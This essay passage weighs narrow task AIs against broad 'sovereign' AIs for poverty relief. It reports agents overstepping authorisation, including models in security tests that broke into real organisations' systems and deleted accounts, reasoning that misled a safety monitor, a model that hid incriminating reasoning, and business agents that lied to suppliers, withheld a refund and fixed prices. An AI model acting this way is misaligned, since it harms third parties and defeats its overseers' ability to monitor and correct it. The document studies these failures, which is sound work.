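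Arbital considers a more neutral rule, which allows consequences that would follow from most ways of reaching the goal. An AI painting cars pink could let the owners notice, since nearly any pink paint has that effect, but it could not use paint that copies itself, since very few kinds do. According to the entry, this rule also has a difficulty. It would let an AI shutting down a nuclear power plant release a typical amount of radioactivity, when people want it to release as little as possible.

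Armstrong and Levinstein's own solution resembles this rule. Someone who wants to get rich from an AI's stock advice would announce, after a year, whether the advice had worked. The AI would then try to keep the world similar to one in which random advice had happened to work just as well. This method requires a reasonable chance of success without the AI, so that the comparison world isn't too strange. For poverty, the comparison would be a world that halved poverty without the AI, probably through rapid economic growth. Such growth has often come with polluted rivers and evicted farmers, so an AI that caused as much pollution and as many evictions would count as low-impact.

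The difficulty remains when language models act as judges. In Overman and Bayati's formula, a clinic that the judges rated far better than doing nothing would add to the penalty, just as a disaster would. The reward for the task might outweigh the added penalty, but only if the designers had already correctly weighted the programme's benefits against its other effects.

### Letting people judge the largest effects

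Even if no formula can separate good effects from bad ones, an impact measure may still be able to rank them by size. Arbital suggests using such a measure to list all of a plan's large effects, so that the AI's operators can decide which to accept. The measure would have to include every large effect, but it would not have to determine whether an effect such as migration is good. After approving the effects they wanted, the operators could tell the AI to keep all the others small.

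The most promising use of impact measures for humanitarian work is to predict a programme's side effects before it begins. A ministry could learn, for example, that a programme would probably raise food prices by 8 percent and bring two million people to the cities, and could then add grain imports and housing to the plan. People in the affected places could object while the plan was still easy to change.

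The size of a side effect is only a rough guide to its importance. Ranked by size, a national change in prices might come far above the loss of a river that 3,000 people depend on. Reviewers would need separate lists for regions and small groups, which would give them more to read. An AI that gains from approvals also has a reason to influence the people who give them.

The number of permission requests may become a problem well before a programme reaches national scale. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs of an office agent and counted how often their system, which judges whether actions are reversible, would have asked for permission. It would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data, so judging reversibility did not reduce the work for people. Those tasks were short, and a poverty programme would involve many thousands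 of decisions, so its reviewers would have to approve whole plans and policies instead of single actions.

### How harms would differ between the designs

Impact measures are mainly meant for a task AI, which typically does harm by damaging things its target leaves out. An AI with a poverty target might damage a forest, for example, if neither the target nor the impact penalty protects it. A sovereign is supposed to weigh the forest along with everything else, and it does harm when it gives something the wrong weight.

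| | Task AI | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | The target or the limits on the AI leave something out | The AI gives something the wrong weight |
| Reach | Whatever the work touches, which for global poverty is a great deal | Every part of life |
| Detectability | Moderate: people can check for harms outside the target, but success may hide them | Low: people may have no agreed standard against which to check the AI's judgement |
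| Reversibility | Better: people can pause between tasks and order repairs, though some losses are permanent | Worse: the AI keeps acting on the same weights and may resist repairs |

A task AI can do what was asked while causing harm that is easy to miss. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 harmless requests. In one, a user wants a script that adds one file to the end of another, without adding it twice if the script is run again. An agent did this by emptying the file it had copied from. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of tasks correctly, but only 37 percent without causing the specific harm the experimenters were checking for. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the experimenters picked tasks on which weaker agents had caused harm. But anyone who checked only the requested result would have passed nearly all of the agents'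 work, much as officials could count wells for the Millennium Development Goals without testing the water.

Once Chen and colleagues knew what to look for, a short program could find the damage. People could look for a poverty programme's side effects similarly, by asking residents, testing rivers and comparing prices. With a sovereign, they might find the changes just as easily but disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Suppose it moved thousands of villages away from flood-prone coasts. The villagers might call this a terrible loss, and the sovereign might answer that it had weighed their attachment to the land against the lives it expected to save. To show that it had weighed these wrongly, people would have to settle the question they had given it.

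A task AI's work is easier to reverse than a sovereign's, but this advantage shrinks the more it does before its next pause. If the task is to halve poverty by 2040, towns and businesses will grow up around its work, and ending the programme would hurt people who rely on it. A series of shorter tasks, such as work on one district's clinics followed by a review, would preserve more of the advantage. A sovereign could also work in small steps, but its mistakes might still last if its values became locked in.

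The sovereign has an advantage in avoiding side effects because it would have a reason to notice harms nobody had told it to look for, such as grain becoming too expensive for people just above the poverty line. If all its weights were nearly right, it might do less damage than a task AI that ignored everything outside its target. People who doubted the weights could add an impact penalty, but, like a penalty on effort, this would also limit help that people want.

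## What present AI agents do with narrow tasks and broad mandates

Companies give AI agents narrow tasks every day, and a few experimenters have put agents in charge of small businesses. Nobody has built a sovereign, or a task AI strong enough to reorganise an economy, but the behaviour of present agents is a first check on the hopes that a narrow task keeps an AI's actions narrow and that an AI with more freedom will use that freedom as its makers intended.

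### Shortcuts that users did not authorise

An agent can have a clear task and still choose a method its user would not allow. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 648 test cases in which an agent can finish the task either by a laborious method that the user has authorised or by a quicker one that the user has not. Across 25,207 runs by 13 language models, more capable models overstepped more often, and the most capable did so at rates between 43 and 61 percent. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one run finished the job without it on 86 percent of the tasks analysed.

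The designers deliberately made the shortcuts attractive, so these rates are far higher than anyone should expect in ordinary use. The link with capability is more worrying, because stronger systems may take shortcuts more often. The link may arise partly because weaker models don't notice a shortcut or can't carry it out, in which case their lower rates owe little to restraint.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. One agent found the right fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Four models attempted every task under various settings, and they did something unauthorised in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs.

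The models overstepped about as often with more time to reason (19.1 percent) as with less (19.3 percent). They overstepped slightly more often when the action did no direct harm. Zhang and colleagues think developers may have trained models to avoid harmful results more than to respect limits. If so, a model could pass many safety tests and still treat a user's instructions as optional whenever it expected no harm.

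Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a task AI is safer if it can consult its users. However, the agents chose whether to ask, so they may have asked in runs where they were already being more careful.

Being good at a task and staying within its limits are also partly separate skills. In the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal about equally often (88.1 and 87.6 percent of runs), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. About half of all runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the user's organisation. Mistakes were roughly twice as common when the item was connected to others, such as one meeting in a weekly series.

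Many of those mistakes involved ambiguous requests. Excluding those cases, 4.1 percent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. If each of 100 tasks carried that same risk independently, an agent would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of making no unauthorised changes.

Real errors are not independent, a supervisor would catch some of them, and the models date from early 2026. Still, an error rate that is tolerable in an email assistant would be unacceptable in an agent that manages payments to millions of households.

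The experimenters in these tests had to specify the limits themselves, which users rarely do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a test states the limits in the prompt, the agent only has to match its actions against that text, whereas in normal use it has to work out the limits from context. The designers of a humanitarian agent could write down some permitted means, as in the draft poverty target, but the agent would have to infer the rest.

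### Security tests that reached real organisations

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target to attack and a piece of secret information to find. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left access open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

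Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. The model tried seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's machine.

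In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that two of the models were biased toward that belief. When separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. It treated the arrival of real security scanners as part of the exercise.

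Anthropic calls the second problem recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Its researchers replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to find out what would have stopped the models.

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the systems were real | Mythos 5 | It said so more often (88 percent of replays instead of 11), but it went outside its test system just as often (about 45 percent) |
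| A flat statement that a system was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never continued by the same route, but in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| A reminder of which systems were permitted, just before the next step | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 90 percent of replays |
| The same reminder three steps earlier | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 40 percent |
| A notice from the real system that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | Contact with the site fell from about 69 to 23 percent |
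| A note to the model prohibiting access | Opus 4.7 | All contact stopped |
| Permission to give up, without penalty, if the test broke down | Research model | It always gave up when replayed from the point where it found its target gone |

The fading effect of reminders matters most for long tasks. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a limit it had just read, but its own recent activity soon outweighed it. If stronger agents behave the same way, instructions at the start of a poverty programme will not be enough, and someone will have to keep repeating the limits or enforce them from outside. The last row is more encouraging. A task seems safer when the AI can end it by honestly reporting failure, so the draft poverty target should reward the AI for reporting that it can't reach the goal by permitted means.

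These models did harm without a broad goal. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other agents and no attempts to conceal evidence. In that respect they resembled Yudkowsky's broom more than a rebellious sovereign. But the broom keeps working after filling the cauldron, whereas these models continued because they had not succeeded. Either a limit on effort or a list of permitted systems would have helped in both cases.

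The incidents are poor evidence of how often such behavior occurs, because the task was itself an attack and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious, though Claude did the second stage of that search. Anthropic was also judging its own models, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

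Anthropic then built simulated versions of the tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In a set of coding tasks that the models could complete only by probing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. More capable models therefore don't necessarily overreach more, although the drift benchmark alone might suggest that they do. But an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the situations were fake. They might behave better or worse in real ones.

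Mythos 5's written reasoning also convinced a monitor that everything was simulated. The monitor was a language model that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and when Anthropic showed it the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because of that reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. People supervising a much stronger AI would have good reason to judge its actions before reading its explanations.

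The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection does not explain what it did.

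### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had a similar incident during testing, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later, and then stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its test environments.

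GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. However, it was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. This makes the drop in flags harder to interpret, though OpenAI also found improvements in tests of the model's actions.

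On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported its own actions.

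Users can often repair an unauthorised change if they hear about it, and they can tolerate some inaccurate reporting if the agent does only what they asked. A task AI that makes unauthorised changes and also reports its work inaccurately leaves them to discover the damage for themselves. The decision shows that a developer can catch this problem and give up a product because of it, but tests might not catch the same problem in an AI that could recognise them and behave better while they lasted.

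### Agents with a business to run

Experiments in which an agent runs a business come closest to testing a broad mandate, because the agent decides what to sell, whom to buy from and how to treat customers. Agents have also misbehaved in these experiments. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business evaluation, although it had earlier called this unethical.

The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs, a small AI company, introduced in February 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed, and when the simulation kept charging the fee, it tried to report a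 cybercrime to the FBI.

In a second version, the agent runs the business for a simulated year under instructions to do whatever it takes to end with as much money as possible. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a variant with competing machines, it organised a price-fixing agreement. Some of its messages suggested that it knew it was in a simulation, so its behaviour with real customers is harder to predict.

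Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried the idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in early 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit, and they warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost roughly a fifth of its money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. At one point it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

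Later in 2025 the shop did much better with newer models, better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. But the agent still considered a contract that would have broken an American law against trading onion futures, and it offered a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic gave much of the credit for the improvement to the procedures, which had narrowed the agent's freedom.

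The real shop lost money because the agent was too eager to please, whereas Opus 4.6 made money in the simulation partly by cheating people. The settings are too different to prove a trend, but they suggest that being good at business does not make an agent fair. Better models may simply be better at doing what the instruction literally rewards.

These agents had wide freedom over methods, but their goal was a single number, so none had a fully open-ended mandate. They resemble an AI told to reduce the published poverty rate more than one told to do what is best for humanity. An AI told to do what is best for humanity would be supposed to care whether the customer got her refund. The experiments are evidence against combining broad discretion with a narrow measure of success, but they do not show whether an AI could work out a broader idea of the good and follow it.

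### The rules developers have written

Developers also try to define in writing how much freedom their models should have. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has covered long-running agents since 2025. Under it, an agent should act only within a scope people have agreed to. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. It must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops until people confirm a new scope. The agent should keep side effects small, prefer reversible steps and tell its users about any important effects. It should not gather resources or avoid shutdown for its own purposes.

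This is close to Yudkowsky's task AI. The document says that a model may consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone tells it to. Such a model could draw up a poverty programme if a user asked for one, but it should not start one on its own.

Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, one that sounds more like preparation for a sovereign. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to giving Claude strict rules, and it hopes that models like Claude will help lift billions of people out of poverty. It also wants Claude to care about the people its work affects, including those who aren't its users.

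For now, though, the constitution puts human oversight ahead of Claude's wider ethical judgment. Claude may refuse a task and explain its objections, but it may not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic's reason is that training is still imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. The company expects to allow Claude more independence as trust grows. Claude is therefore meant to have some of a sovereign's concern for people while accepting correction like a task AI. Both companies' documents also rule out some orders, such as requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, so neither describes a genie that obeys every command. Both also let the model work in almost any field, unlike Suleyman's proposal.

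Like a sovereign, an AI that follows Anthropic's approach can notice harms that nobody has told it to look for. But the constitution also relies more on judgment, which failed in the security incidents. Under the constitution, Claude was already supposed to be especially careful before deciding that a situation is unreal or that a limit doesn't apply, and to report that it can't do a task rather than get around a safeguard, but Mythos 5 did the opposite within the year.

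Training may explain part of this gap. Anthropic had prepared exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and only accepting failure earned a reward. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Staff found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake, and a version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning. Customers want agents that persist, so developers will keep having to decide whether to use such exercises, whichever kind of document they have written.

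### Phone data and cash aid in Togo

AI already helps to relieve poverty, though in a much smaller role. When the pandemic began in 2020, Togo's government started an emergency cash programme called Novissi. The government had no complete register of households for finding the poorest, and sending out survey teams would have been slow and dangerous. To extend the programme to rural areas, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers including Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock.

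They first used satellite images and other data to choose the 100 poorest of the country's nearly 400 cantons. They then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living conditions, and trained a model to find patterns of phone use that went with low consumption. They used the model to estimate how poor other subscribers in those cantons were. People below a cut-off could register by phone and received monthly payments of roughly 13 to 15 dollars as mobile money. The programme reached well over 100,000 people in this way.

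In *Nature* in 2022, Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with its alternatives by exclusion errors, cases in which a poor person who should have qualified did not. The model made 4 to 21 percent fewer errors than the geographic methods the government had considered. It would have made 9 to 35 percent more than methods based on a comprehensive social register, which Togo did not have. The model was thus a good choice in an emergency, but worse than the ordinary administrative records of a richer state. People without a phone, who are often among the poorest, could not benefit directly.

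The researchers later compared people who had received payments with people randomly assigned to wait for them. Surveys showed that the payments improved food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic position. The phone data did not reveal these benefits. Patterns that helped distinguish poorer people from richer ones were little help in detecting whether the same person's life had improved over a few months.

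A more ambitious AI agent that judged its work by the phone model would have concluded that a useful programme was failing. It might then have cut the payments or found ways to change how people used their phones. In Togo neither could happen, because the model only produced estimates. Officials and their partners decided how much to pay, for how long and where, and researchers checked the results by asking people.

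The Novissi model only identified who was probably poor, within a programme that people had already designed and paid for. In Bostrom's terms, it was a narrow oracle, very far from an agent with orders to end poverty. A stronger AI might have found more of the people this model missed, including those without phones, but someone would still have had to authorize it to look for them.
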